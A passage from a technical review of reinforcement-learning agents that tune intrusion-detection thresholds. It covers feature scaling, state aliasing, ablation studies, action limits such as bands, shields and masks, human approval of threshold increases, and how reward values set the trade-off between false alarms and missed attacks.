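If 1,000 flows have a mean of 3,000 bytes and a standard deviation of 2,000, a 5,000-byte flow scales to 1.0. A single 1,000,000-byte flow then raises the mean to about 4,000 and the standard deviation to about 31,600, so a 5,000-byte flow now scales to 0.03. It would take about 1.2 million more ordinary flows to bring the standard deviation back within 10% of its old value.

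Such jumps are likely in network data, which is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few observations are far larger than the rest. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) analysed a month of records from decoy sensors run by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The sensors logged 13,244,068 events from 133,429 source addresses, with a mean of 99 events per address and a median of 4.

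One defence is to freeze the scaler after training. The 5,000-byte flow then stays at 0.5 under min-max scaling, but the large one scales to 100, when nothing in training exceeded 1. In the example, the agent would value raising the threshold at 200, a figure extrapolated from a range it never trained on. Clipping prevents this by cutting every scaled value off at fixed limits:

x″ = min(upper limit, max(lower limit, x′))

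With limits of 0 and 1, the large flow becomes 1, as do flows of 10,000 bytes and ten gigabytes. The agent should react when someone copies a whole database out of the network, but it can't detect that from this feature.

If the program updates its running statistics with the raw value and clips only the scaled result, a very large flow still inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the scaled differences between later flows. Clipping the raw value before the update protects the statistics, but someone has to choose the limit in bytes.

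Quantile scaling replaces a value with its rank, the share of reference values that are no larger:

x′ = (number of reference values ≤ x) / n

One enormous flow barely changes the rank of the others. But ranks don't show how far apart values are, so with 1,000 reference flows, the two largest differ by 0.001 whether they are a hundred bytes or a gigabyte apart. Ranking also enlarges small differences among common values. If Möller's addresses were ranked by event count, those with one to four events would take up at least half of the scale, and aggressive scanners would share the rest with all the addresses in between.

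| Scaler | 5,000-byte flow before the large one | 5,000-byte flow afterwards | The 1,000,000-byte flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, updated | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Min-max, frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Min-max, frozen and clipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.03 | 31.6 |
| Quantile (if 85% of flows are no larger) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |

Taking the logarithm before scaling reduces the problem. With log(1 + x), updating the maximum moves the 5,000-byte flow from 0.92 to 0.62, and the large flow remains distinguishable from one of 10,000 bytes. A policy could still choose differently at 0.62 than at 0.92, so it's still necessary to control when the scaler updates.

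### A learning target that moves with the scaler

A scaler that keeps updating during training also changes the target that Q-learning uses to correct its estimates. In the earlier Q-learning example, a next state worth 3.0 gave a target of 3.7. If the scaler then changes that state's input from 0.5 to 0.005, the network may value the state at 1.0, and the target falls to 1.9 although the agent has learned nothing new. A deep Q-network computes its targets with an older copy of the weights, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the scaler changes that copy's inputs too.

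The controlled studies of whether scaling matters in practice use simulated robots and other control tasks, not network traffic. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, found observation scaling crucial on every task except Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It found little evidence that clipping the scaled values helped. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared ways to scale the inputs of modules that reward an agent for exploring. Scaling with running statistics generally gave less variance and better final performance than min-max scaling.

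*SimBa* looks more closely at when scaling happens. Agents that learn from stored past steps can scale each observation on arrival and store the result, or store the raw observation and scale it at each use. Scaling on arrival means that identical observations can be stored with different values depending on when they arrived. It performed worse than scaling at each use over five training runs on hard simulated walking tasks. Freezing the scaling statistics after the first 5,000 samples was also slightly worse than updating them. But frozen statistics computed beforehand from expert data did as well as the best method that kept updating them, so the frozen scaler probably did worse because its early sample was unrepresentative.

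Scalers that follow recent data had mixed results in the newest comparison. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, trained the same basic agent without scaling, with scaling based on statistics over all past observations, and with scaling based on their own adaptive statistics. They summarized the results with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half.

| Benchmark | No scaling | All past observations | Adaptive statistics |
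|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, 28 tasks | 645 | 804 | 834 |
| Gym, 5 tasks | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.30 |

Scaling over all past observations helped on both benchmarks. The adaptive version was best on the first benchmark and worst on the second, although its plain mean on the second was still better than with no scaling (1.55 against 1.29).

The adaptive method updates its running mean with each episode's mean, m ← βm + (1 − β)μ, and updates the average square the same way. With β at 0.99, the influence of one episode halves about every 69 episodes, so an outlier fades fairly soon. The method also excludes episodes with abnormally low reward, on the grounds that exploration probably caused them. That rule would suit a tuning agent poorly, because an attack may have got through during a period of very low reward, and on a live network the reward may not be known at all.

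Statistics over all past observations have the opposite weakness, because they hardly move once the count is large. Suppose a scaler has processed a month of traffic and a feature's average then doubles permanently. After another month at the same event rate, the running mean is only halfway to the new level. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) uses the ordinary running mean for its control tasks but describes weighted means as ideal when recent observations matter more. Growing network traffic seems to be such a case. However, a scaler that adapts quickly will also treat a week-long flood as normal, which an attacker might exploit.

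There is also evidence that changing the scaling during training can be harmless. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), researchers trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and recalculated the scaling after every episode. They found that this made no significant difference to the stability or speed of learning, or to the final policy, and concluded that the network adapts to each change through further training. The result has limited implications for tuning agents, because a cart's position and a pole's angle don't suddenly grow a hundredfold, and because a frozen policy in service gets no further training and so cannot adapt to a new scale.

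If the policy will be frozen during deployment, the evidence therefore favours freezing the scaler too, using statistics from an archive long enough to include backup nights, month ends and software updates. The operator can then count how often live values fall outside the archive's range.

### Saving the scaler with the policy

Möller's agent decides when to move an attacker from a simple decoy to a more realistic one. It learns from live traffic, so its scaler has to update continuously. The scaler standardises numeric features with Welford's algorithm, clips extreme values, and saves its running statistics to disk so that the scale stays the same when the program restarts. Möller presents the system as a prototype and claims no validation at field scale, so the design is sensible but unproven on a busy network.

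Without the saved file, the agent would get almost no useful information from its input for a while after a restart. The first observation equals the new mean, so it scales to 0 whatever its size. If the second differs from the first, it scales to 1 or −1, because two different values each lie one standard deviation from their mean. If the first flow were smaller than 6,000 bytes, the agent would receive the same input for a second flow of 6,000 bytes as for one of six gigabytes.

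A policy's weights work as intended only with the feature scaling used in training, so the operator should give the policy and its scaler one version number and restore them together. Suppose this month's policy raises too many alerts, and the operator restores last month's weights but keeps this month's scaling statistics. If a feature value that was scaled to 1.0 last month is now scaled to 0.03, the restored policy may behave like neither version. The saved package should also include the order and units of the features, the clipping limits, the rule for missing values and the detector version, since a new detector can produce the same score for different traffic.

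Missing values are worth checking separately because Möller's preprocessing fills missing numbers with zero, and a duration of zero seconds can also be a real measurement. If a sensor stopped reporting durations, its data would look like data from a sensor that observes only instantaneous connections.

### One state for a backup and a scan

Scaling can make different situations look almost alike to the agent, and leaving out a feature can make them look identical, which researchers call state aliasing. Suppose a tuning agent observes only the hourly traffic volume and the number of alerts. If a nightly backup and an attacker scanning the network for open services both produce high volume and 300 alerts, the agent has to choose the same action for both.

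Say that raising the threshold during a backup earns +1, because it spares analysts 300 false alarms, and raising it during a scan earns −5. Keeping the threshold earns 0 in either case. If 95% of such hours in training were backups, raising is worth

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70

and the agent learns to raise the threshold during every scan. If more than one in six of these hours were scans, it would learn to keep the threshold during every backup. Neither more training nor a larger network would help. Adding the number of distinct machines contacted would, since a backup typically goes to one server and a scan touches hundreds.

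Rounding also causes aliasing. Gu and colleagues sort the rates in their agent's state into bins. If the bins were ten percentage points wide, false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 9% would fall into the same bin. In the earlier example of a million flows, those rates would produce about 1,000 and about 90,000 false alarms.

Möller's agent assigns the country of a source address to one of 32 slots with a hash function, a fixed formula that spreads values over the slots. There are about 250 country codes, so nearly eight countries share a slot on average, and the agent cannot distinguish them by this feature. The agent also receives the number of the network operator that owns the address as an ordinary numeric input, although the number is only a label. After scaling, operators 3,320 and 3,321 have almost the same input value, even if one is a telephone company and the other a hosting firm popular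 with attackers.

The choice of features also limits the detector, because no threshold can recover information the features don't capture. Gu and colleagues plotted the entropy of addresses, protocols and ports for four household devices in five-minute windows. Address and protocol entropy changed during most attacks. During a UDP flood, which overwhelms a device with packets that need no connection, neither differed clearly from normal, while port entropy showed a larger gap. A tuning agent that controlled only the address threshold would have had to accept more false alarms to catch more of that flood. Gu and colleagues therefore combine the features. The comparison is visual, and the flood appears in the plot for one motion sensor on one day, so it shows that features can differ in this way but not how often they do.

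The division by log N in their entropy formula is also a scaling step, and it can hide the difference between normal traffic and a scan because N counts only the values that occur in the same window. A plug that splits its packets evenly between two ports scores 1, and so does a scan that sends one packet to each of 1,000 ports. Before the division, the entropies are 1 bit and about 10 bits. Dividing by the logarithm of all 65,536 possible ports instead would give 0.06 and 0.62, which a threshold could easily separate.

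### Information that is available only in the experiment

Adding features until no two states look the same to the agent brings a different risk, because some features, which researchers call shortcut features, predict attacks only in the training data. If every attack in a dataset came from one laboratory machine, the source address alone would identify them. If the researchers launched all the attacks in the afternoon, an agent could learn to relax its threshold at night.

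Möller's agent receives the time of day, the country and the network operator. Each could become a shortcut, but they can also be useful. The hour helps to tell a nightly backup from an afternoon scan, though it fails against an attacker who scans during the backup. The number of machines contacted is safer, because contacting many machines is part of scanning. A designer can test for shortcuts by evaluating the policy on attacks from addresses and at hours that had no attacks in training.

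Preprocessing can leak information in a less visible way. Suppose the largest flow is 10,000 bytes in January and 1,000,000 in February. If a researcher fits the scaler to both months, trains on January and tests on February, 5,000 bytes is scaled to 0.005 in both training and testing. The test therefore never includes the drop from 0.5 to 0.005 that would occur if the scaler were fitted to January and then refitted to include February. An operator who switched the policy on at the end of January would not know February's maximum, so the policy depends on information that is available in the experiment but not in service, as it does when the state includes labels.

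Selecting features on the whole dataset leaks more directly, because the selection can favour features that happen to fit the test records. *Enhancing Classification Performance via Reinforcement Learning for Feature Selection* (Ghazagh Jahed and Sadat Tavana, 2024) uses a reinforcement learning agent to choose among nine features in a medical dataset of 116 patients. As described, the procedure scales the whole dataset, then lets the agent search for features that give a classifier high accuracy. The paper reports accuracies of 87% and 88%. The test set has only 12 patients, so a single pass through it could give 83% or 92%, but nothing in between. The reported figures must be averages or include patients from the training set.

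Nine features allow 512 combinations. A classifier that guessed at random would get at least 10 of 12 patients right about 2% of the time, so if the combinations behaved like independent guesses, about ten of them would reach that score by luck. The agent could have selected one of these combinations if its reward came from the test patients. To prevent this, researchers can split the data by time, fit the scaler and choose the features using only the earlier part, and test once on the later part.

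### Removing a feature to measure its effect

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an ablation study of agents that defend a simulated factory network by removing malware, restoring machines and setting up decoys. An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs. The score is a penalty, so zero is perfect. One agent averaged −17.71 with all its inputs, −44.70 without the information on which machines the attacker had scanned, and −781.23 without the information on which machines the attacker controlled.

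Foley and colleagues present the ablation as a way to explain agents after training. It measures how much a finished policy depends on an input, which can differ greatly from how well an agent would do if trained without it. The result also depends on what value replaces the hidden input. If hiding the attacker's access meant setting those bits to zero, the agent probably read every machine as clean, and the −781.23 measures the damage from mistaking compromised machines for clean ones. For a tuning agent, that result would be relevant to a failed sensor, but a designer deciding whether to buy the sensor would need to retrain the agent without it.

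The input encoding also affected how consistently the agents scored and how well they handled an unfamiliar attacker. Two agents trained against an attacker who takes the direct route to the factory's main server. One received 53 bits as input, and the other received 27 numbers summarising activity and compromise on each machine. Their average scores against that attacker were close, at −14.43 and −12.95, but the standard deviation over 1,000 simulated attacks was 30.28 for the 53-bit agent and 6.19 for the 27-number agent. Against an attacker who explores the network more widely, which neither agent had met in training, the 27-number agent did worse, scoring −269.64 compared with −145.26 for the 53-bit agent.

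These standard deviations measure variation across repeated attacks on one trained agent, and Foley and colleagues evaluated the best-performing agents from training. The standard deviations therefore don't show whether a second training run with the same inputs would produce a similar agent. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measured variation between training runs by training two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. On a task that requires swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs.

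At that failure rate, five training runs have a 17% chance of containing no failures. A single run without a feature has a 30% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the feature, and the researcher would probably blame the missing input. The interquartile mean, which Liu and colleagues use, can hide the problem further because it discards the worst quarter of the results. An operator who installs one trained policy could still get one from that quarter. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. Many tuning agents have only a few inputs and actions, so repeating an ablation over dozens of seeds should be practical.

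## How far can the choice of actions limit the harm?

An operator may unknowingly install a policy from a failed training run, and the damage it can do depends on which settings the designer lets it choose. A limit on the agent's actions works without labels and regardless of what the agent has learned, and an engineer can verify it by reading a few lines of code. But it bounds only the setting, and the number of attacks that get through also depends on how the detector scores them.

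### Why nobody notices a threshold that is too high

A tuning agent blocks nothing and disconnects nobody, but its mistakes can last much longer than those of a defensive agent that acts on the network directly, because the worst ones produce no complaints. If an agent that acts directly isolates the wrong server, users lose a service and complain, and an engineer can reconnect it.

Suppose benign flows have anomaly scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.10, and the scores of one kind of attack have mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.08. For a threshold T,

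false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − 0.40) / 0.10)

miss rate = Φ((T − 0.85) / 0.08)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a million flows, of which 1,000 are malicious, this gives:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Missed attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 22,727 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 0.13% | 3.0% | 1,349 | 30 | 42% |
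| 0.80 | 0.003% | 26.6% | 32 | 266 | 96% |
| 1.00 | almost 0 | 97.0% | 0 | 970 | almost 100% |

If the agent lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60, the queue grows from about 2,300 alerts to almost 24,000, and the analysts will notice the same day. If it raises the threshold to 0.80, the queue shrinks to about 770 alerts, and nearly all of them are real. Every figure the operator can easily collect improves, but missed attacks rise from 30 to 266.

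### Lists, steps, bands and profiles

The least restricted agent can choose any threshold from 0 to 1. This gives it the most room to adapt, but a single bad decision can switch the detector off.

Some agents, such as Gu and colleagues' agent for household devices, must choose a threshold from a fixed list. An engineer can replay recorded attacks against each threshold on the list, and the agent can't set one higher than the highest listed. The protection therefore depends on which values are on the list, and the ADT agent of Yang and colleagues can choose only 0 or 1.

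Small steps limit how fast the threshold moves but not how far. The agent built by Yar and colleagues moves the threshold in steps of 0.01, limited only to the range from 0 to 1. This is harmless in their system because the threshold stops moving after training, but a live agent that took one upward step an hour from 0.51 could stop its detector from raising alerts in about two days.

A band keeps the threshold between a floor and a ceiling. With a band of 0.60 to 0.80, the agent can miss at most 26.6% of the attack in the example, compared with 97% at a threshold of 1. Designers can also limit how far the threshold moves at each step. At 0.02 an hour, the agent needs five hours to get from 0.70 to the ceiling, and the miss rate rises from 3.0% to 5.2%, 8.5%, 13.0%, 19.1% and finally 26.6%. The delay helps only if somebody is watching the threshold itself, since the alert queue would just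 show fewer alerts. An automatic message after three consecutive increases would be easy to add.

With pre-approved profiles, the agent chooses among complete configurations that people have tested, such as one for office hours, one for backup nights and one for a suspected intrusion. This matters most when there are several settings. Four detectors with five permitted thresholds each have 625 combinations, too many for most teams to test by hand, but three profiles need only three tests. A profile can also change settings for only part of the network, as when the one for backup nights raises the threshold just for the backup server.

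| Design | Highest threshold it can reach | Miss rate there | Time from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any threshold | 1.00 | 97.0% | One decision |
| List of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 26.6% | One decision |
| Steps of 0.02 an hour, no band | 1.00 | 97.0% | 15 hours |
| Band from 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 26.6% | One decision |
| The same band with steps of 0.02 an hour | 0.80 | 26.6% | 5 hours |
| Profiles with thresholds of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.76 | 0.76 | 13.0% | One decision |

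All these limits make the agent adapt less well when it is right. Suppose a three-hour backup raises the mean benign score from 0.40 to 0.55, a million flows pass every hour, and the agent recognises the backup as it starts.

| What the agent may do | False alarms in three hours | Miss rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to 0.85 | 4,000 | 50.0% |
| Jump to the ceiling of 0.80 | 18,600 | 26.6% |
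| Move up by 0.02 an hour, reaching 0.76 | 91,100 | 13.0% |
| Stay at 0.70 | 200,200 | 3.0% |

The step limit produces about 72,000 more false alarms than the band alone, and the backup ends before the threshold reaches the agent's target. Whether the extra alarms are acceptable depends on how likely an intruder is to be active during the backup, which the operator doesn't know. The step limit also slows the threshold's return to a lower value. After the first sign of an attack, the agent needs five hours to lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, so it makes sense to limit upward steps more tightly than downward ones.

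### What the band does not cover

The cap of 26.6% holds for one attack with one distribution of scores. If a stealthier attack has scores with mean 0.65 and the same standard deviation, the detector misses 26.6% of it at the floor of 0.60, 73.4% at 0.70 and 97.0% at the ceiling. The band allows all three thresholds but prevents the agent from going below 0.60, where it would catch more. A designer can quote a maximum miss rate only for attacks that someone has recorded or simulated, and should give a separate figure for each kind.

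The cap also disappears if the agent controls a sensitivity setting as well as the threshold. Suppose a change to that setting lowers every score by 0.10. The original attack then has a mean score of 0.75, and at a threshold of 0.80 the detector misses 73.4% of it, even though the threshold stayed within its band. The designer has to limit both settings together, most simply by holding one of them constant.

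### Raw scores, quantiles and alert budgets

Retraining the detector can shift the scores in the same way, even when the agent does nothing. If a new version scores everything 0.10 lower, it still separates benign traffic from attacks as well as the old one did. But a raw-score threshold of 0.70 now misses 26.6% of the attack instead of 3.0%, and a threshold at the 0.80 ceiling misses 73.4%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in a neighbouring field. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case,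 it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores rank harmful prompts above benign ones, never changed by more than 0.0058. A team that checked only this figure would have found nothing wrong. Intrusion detectors may drift by different amounts, but they have the same weakness, because the meaning of a raw-score threshold changes whenever the meaning of the scores changes.

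Designers can avoid this by expressing the threshold as a quantile of benign scores, which amounts to choosing a false-alarm rate. In the example, the raw threshold of 0.70 becomes a false-alarm rate of 0.13% of benign flows. After retraining, that rate corresponds to a raw threshold of 0.60, and the miss rate stays at 3.0%.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that uses benign samples to calibrate the raw scores of each new detector version. A calibrated score of 0.3 always corresponds to a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. An agent that chose its threshold on this scale could keep the same band of thresholds after a detector update.

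Berlin tested the calibration on credit-card fraud. On data not used for fitting, the false-alarm rate was within 2.3% of its target, in relative terms, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and 7.2% off for a target of 0.01%. The test used one detector and one split of the data, so it shows that the scale can be accurate but not how accurate it remains over a series of real updates.

The calibration needs many benign samples. Berlin's rule of thumb for estimating a false-alarm rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, is

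n ≈ 4 / (r² · p)

For p = 0.1% and r = 25%, that is 64,000 samples. For p of about 0.003%, the rate at the 0.80 ceiling in the example, it is two million. A busy network produces that many flows quickly, but the team also has to be reasonably sure they are benign.

The miss rate can also change while the false-alarm rate is held constant. If the new detector scored benign traffic 0.10 lower and attacks 0.20 lower, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.13%, but the miss rate would rise from 3.0% to 26.6%. Berlin therefore compares detection rates separately before releasing a new version.

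An alert budget is a simpler unit. The system raises alerts for the highest-scoring observations, up to a fixed number. This needs no benign sample and still works after retraining that shifts all scores equally, but it fails when attacks become more common. With 1,000 attacks per million flows, a budget of 2,300 alerts gives nearly the same result as a threshold of 0.70. With 10,000 attacks, at least 7,700 raise no alert.

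Setting the threshold at a quantile of all recent traffic has the same weakness. Shire and Kim tried carrying a threshold over to an updated model by choosing the new value that flagged the same share of unlabelled prompts. When they injected high-scoring harmful prompts as 2% of that traffic, the guardrail flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

It is therefore safest to define a band by the false-alarm rate measured on a protected set of benign samples. An alert budget is better for planning staffing, and the operator can show it next to the threshold without using it to set the threshold.

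### Limits on average cost

The limits so far sit outside the learning process. A designer can also put one inside it, with a constrained Markov decision process. This adds a cost c to the usual reward r, and the agent solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost and d is the limit. For a tuning agent, the cost might be the number of alerts or, in training on a labelled archive, the number of missed attacks.

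*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, explains why subtracting a penalty from the reward is not enough. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if the penalty has the wrong scale. The usual solution method adjusts the penalty automatically. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the problem becomes

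min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of the constrained quantity. During training, λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit d and falls while the policy is below it. The designer has to choose only d, which can be set in familiar units, such as 2,000 alerts an hour.

The constraint applies to an expected total, so it allows individual bad steps. If the average miss rate over a day may not exceed 5%, a policy can spend 23 hours at a threshold of 0.60 and one hour at 1.00, because its average is 4.1%. During that one hour, it misses 97% of attacks. The average also covers many episodes, so a policy that misses every attack on one day in 25 and none on the other days is acceptable too. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), deep reinforcement learning also typically cannot guarantee that, during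 training, the agent never follows a policy that violates the limit.

A state-wise constraint is stricter. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every time step t, where x_t is the state and h is positive only in unsafe states. A ceiling of 0.80 on the threshold has this form, with h equal to the threshold minus 0.80, and one line of code enforces it exactly. A state-wise limit on the miss rate would be far more useful, but no code can check it on a live network because nobody knows which attacks were missed.

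Alert volume, by contrast, is known every hour, so it is easy to constrain. If the limit is 2,000 alerts an hour and a threshold of 0.70 produces 2,300, λ rises and the agent raises the threshold. A cap on alerts can only push the threshold up, towards missed attacks that nobody notices. The cap protects analysts from too many alerts, but protecting the network requires a separate ceiling on the threshold.

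The operator can also require a minimum number of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.80, about one benign flow in 32,000 raises an alert, or roughly 760 false alarms a day at a million flows an hour. If analysts close only 50 alerts a day as false, either the threshold is above its ceiling or the scores have shifted. This check needs only the verdicts on investigated alerts, so the operator can run it while the system is in use.

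Constraints can also apply to how much the setting changes. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, train an agent that decides how much effort to put into patching software, with a limited budget and a penalty proportional to the size of each change. In simulations using records of real vulnerabilities, the agent reduced the average number of open vulnerabilities by over 90% compared with existing practice, on the same overall budget. This figure doesn't carry over to detection thresholds, because patching is a different task, with a backlog that defenders can count.

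The form of the cost does carry over. In Ghafouri and colleagues' water network, each change of threshold cost 10, so moving from 0.70 to 0.80 would cost 10 in one jump but 50 in five small steps. A cost per change therefore favours rare, large jumps. A cost proportional to the distance would be the same for both routes, so it wouldn't penalise moving slowly.

### Shields and action masks

A shield is a fixed rule outside the policy that stops forbidden actions, whatever the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that computes the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. It interferes only when an action could lead to a violation.

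The model lets the shield account for future limits. Suppose the threshold may be 0.80 overnight but must be back at 0.70 by eight in the morning, and it can fall by only 0.02 an hour. A rule that checks only the current hour would still allow 0.80 at seven, too late to reach 0.70 by eight. A shield that models the step limit makes the agent start lowering the threshold by three.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to handle an unsafe action. If an agent with a ceiling of 0.80 proposes 0.86, projection changes it to the nearest permitted value, 0.80. Replacement substitutes another safe action, such as a standard setting of 0.70. Masking removes 0.86 from the agent's options before it chooses.

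In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three methods kept both systems safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Replacement also seems preferable for tuning, because a policy that outputs 0.86 may have misread its state, and projection would still set the threshold to the most permissive value allowed.

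These guarantees hold only if the shield can observe the state and has a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. The model is trivial for the rule "the threshold stays at or below 0.80", but for "the detector misses at most 5% of attacks" it would have to include every future attack. The same gap exists in other industries. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers chemical plants and similar systems, concludes that guarantees for hard constraints still need significant research.

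A masking experiment in cyber defence illustrates both the benefit of masking and a common misreading. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, trained agents in IPMSRL, a simulator of a ship's control system under cyber-attack. At each step the agent receives alerts and either waits or contains, cleans or restores one machine. In the hard setting, each machine has a 3% chance per step of showing a false alert, each infected machine has only a 75% chance per step of raising its alert, some alerts arrive late, and a quarter of the agent's actions fail.

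Wilson and colleagues masked actions that made no sense, such as restoring a critical machine that was already online or acting on one where another action was in progress. They compared PPO agents with and without masks against a set of hand-written rules. Higher rewards are better:

| Setting | PPO without masks | PPO with masks | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.104 | 0.816 | 0.883 |
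| Hard | −2.791 | −0.743 | −1.895 |

Masking helped considerably in both settings, and the agents learned faster, but the hand-written rules still did slightly better in the medium setting. The figures are average rewards over four training runs per configuration, so they are evidence that masks make learning easier, but not that they prevent disasters. Wilson and colleagues leave masks based on safety-critical criteria to future work.

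One of the masks could even do harm. It forbids the agent to contain or clean a machine that has no alert. This rule would stop an agent from disrupting healthy machines at random, but it also prevents the agent from acting on an infection the detector has missed until an alert appears. A tuning agent would have the same problem with a mask that let it lower the threshold only after a confirmed attack.

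Masks and shields also have to stay in place after training. Wilson and colleagues note that a policy trained with masks needs the same masks when deployed, because it never learned to avoid the forbidden actions. A shield that corrects actions can mislead the agent if the training log records the reward under the wrong action. Suppose the agent proposes 0.86 and the shield applies 0.70. If the log stores the resulting reward under 0.86, the agent learns that 0.86 works well. Logging the applied action avoids this. Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when the agent received a small penalty each time the safety check intervened.

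### Fallback settings and human approval

Some failures call for replacing the agent's decisions with a fixed threshold. A monitor can make the switch if an input is missing, live values leave the range of the training archive, someone has installed a new detector version, or the agent has proposed several forbidden actions in a row. The best fixed threshold from historical data is the obvious choice, since the agent has to outperform it anyway. The operator should store it as a benign false-alarm rate, because a raw value of 0.70 would miss 26.6% of the attack after the retraining described above, when the fallback would be needed.

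Falling back gives up the agent's benefit, and a monitor that triggers too easily can remove most of it. If the monitor treats every unusual night as a fault, the threshold stays at 0.70 through each backup and produces about 200,000 false alarms. The agent then sets the threshold only on ordinary days, when a fixed threshold would probably work as well.

Human approval is useful for raising the threshold, because a higher threshold hides attacks. Requiring approval for every change would be slow and is mostly unnecessary. The agent can lower the threshold on its own within the band, since analysts quickly notice a lower threshold and can reverse it.

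Applied literally, this rule lets the agent lower the threshold freely but makes it wait for approval to raise it again. For example, the agent might drop to 0.60 because of a suspicious hour that turns out to be harmless, then wait four hours for approval to return to 0.70. At a million flows an hour, that wait would produce about 85,000 extra false alarms, and tired analysts will soon approve every request. It is better to let the agent return to the standard setting without approval and to require approval only for going above it.

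Before approving a higher threshold, the operator can check how many known attacks it would have hidden. For an increase from 0.70 to 0.80, the operator can use the verdicts on recent alerts that scored between those values. In the example, there are about 1,550 such alerts per million flows, and 236 of them (15%) were real attacks. Without this check, the operator would overlook the same attacks as the agent, because the forecast submitted with the request includes the two-thirds drop in alerts and the 96% precision, but not the number of attacks missed.

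This evidence stops arriving after the threshold is raised because those flows no longer trigger alerts. The operator can keep some of it by still sending a random tenth of those flows to the analysts. This adds about 155 cases per million flows and finds around 24 attacks, a far better yield than sampling all silent flows. The sample doesn't cover attacks that score below 0.70, but the operator can use it to estimate how many attacks are missed because of the increase, and can set a rule in advance for reversing the increase.

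## What does the reward teach the agent to prefer?

A band or a shield limits how far the threshold can move, and within those limits the agent learns to set it where reward is highest. In many designs, the agent receives one reward value for each of four outcomes: a detected attack, a missed attack, a false alarm, and benign traffic that triggers no alert. Together, these values determine how many extra false alarms the agent will accept to avoid one missed attack. Designers seldom state that number, but readers can calculate it from the published values.

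### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Let h, m, a and s be the rewards for a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence. With prevalence p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the average reward per observation is

reward = p · [d·h + (1 − d)·m] + (1 − p) · [f·a + (1 − f)·s]

Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by some amount Δd and the false-alarm rate by some amount Δf. The average reward then changes by

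p · Δd · (h − m) − (1 − p) · Δf · (s − a)

The first term is the gain from misses that become hits, and the second is the loss from correct silences that become false alarms. Lowering the threshold therefore pays when

Δd / Δf > [(1 − p) / p] · [(s − a) / (h − m)]

The exchange rate, (h − m) / (s − a), is the number of false alarms that reduce the agent's reward as much as one miss does. The prevalence of attacks has a separate effect, because when attacks are rarer, more observations are benign and could raise a false alarm.

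The same condition is easier to apply to an alert queue in another form. Lowering the threshold pays if the share of real attacks among the extra alerts is above

(s − a) / [(s − a) + (h − m)]

The agent for household devices in *Towards Learning-automation IoT Attack Detection through Reinforcement Learning* receives 14 points for detecting an attack, 12 for correctly staying silent, −3 for a false alarm and −15 for a missed attack. Detecting an attack instead of missing it adds 29 points, and raising a false alarm instead of staying silent subtracts 15. One miss counts as much as 1.93 false alarms, so extra alerts increase the total reward only if more than 15/44 (34%) of them are real attacks.

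In the previous section's example, only 15% of the alerts added by lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 were real, so an agent with these rewards would lose about 12,900 points per million flows by making that change.

Gu and colleagues also include a penalty for each alert, which they set to 0. If it were 5, a miss would count only as much as 1.2 false alarms, and 45% of the extra alerts would have to be real for the agent to break even.

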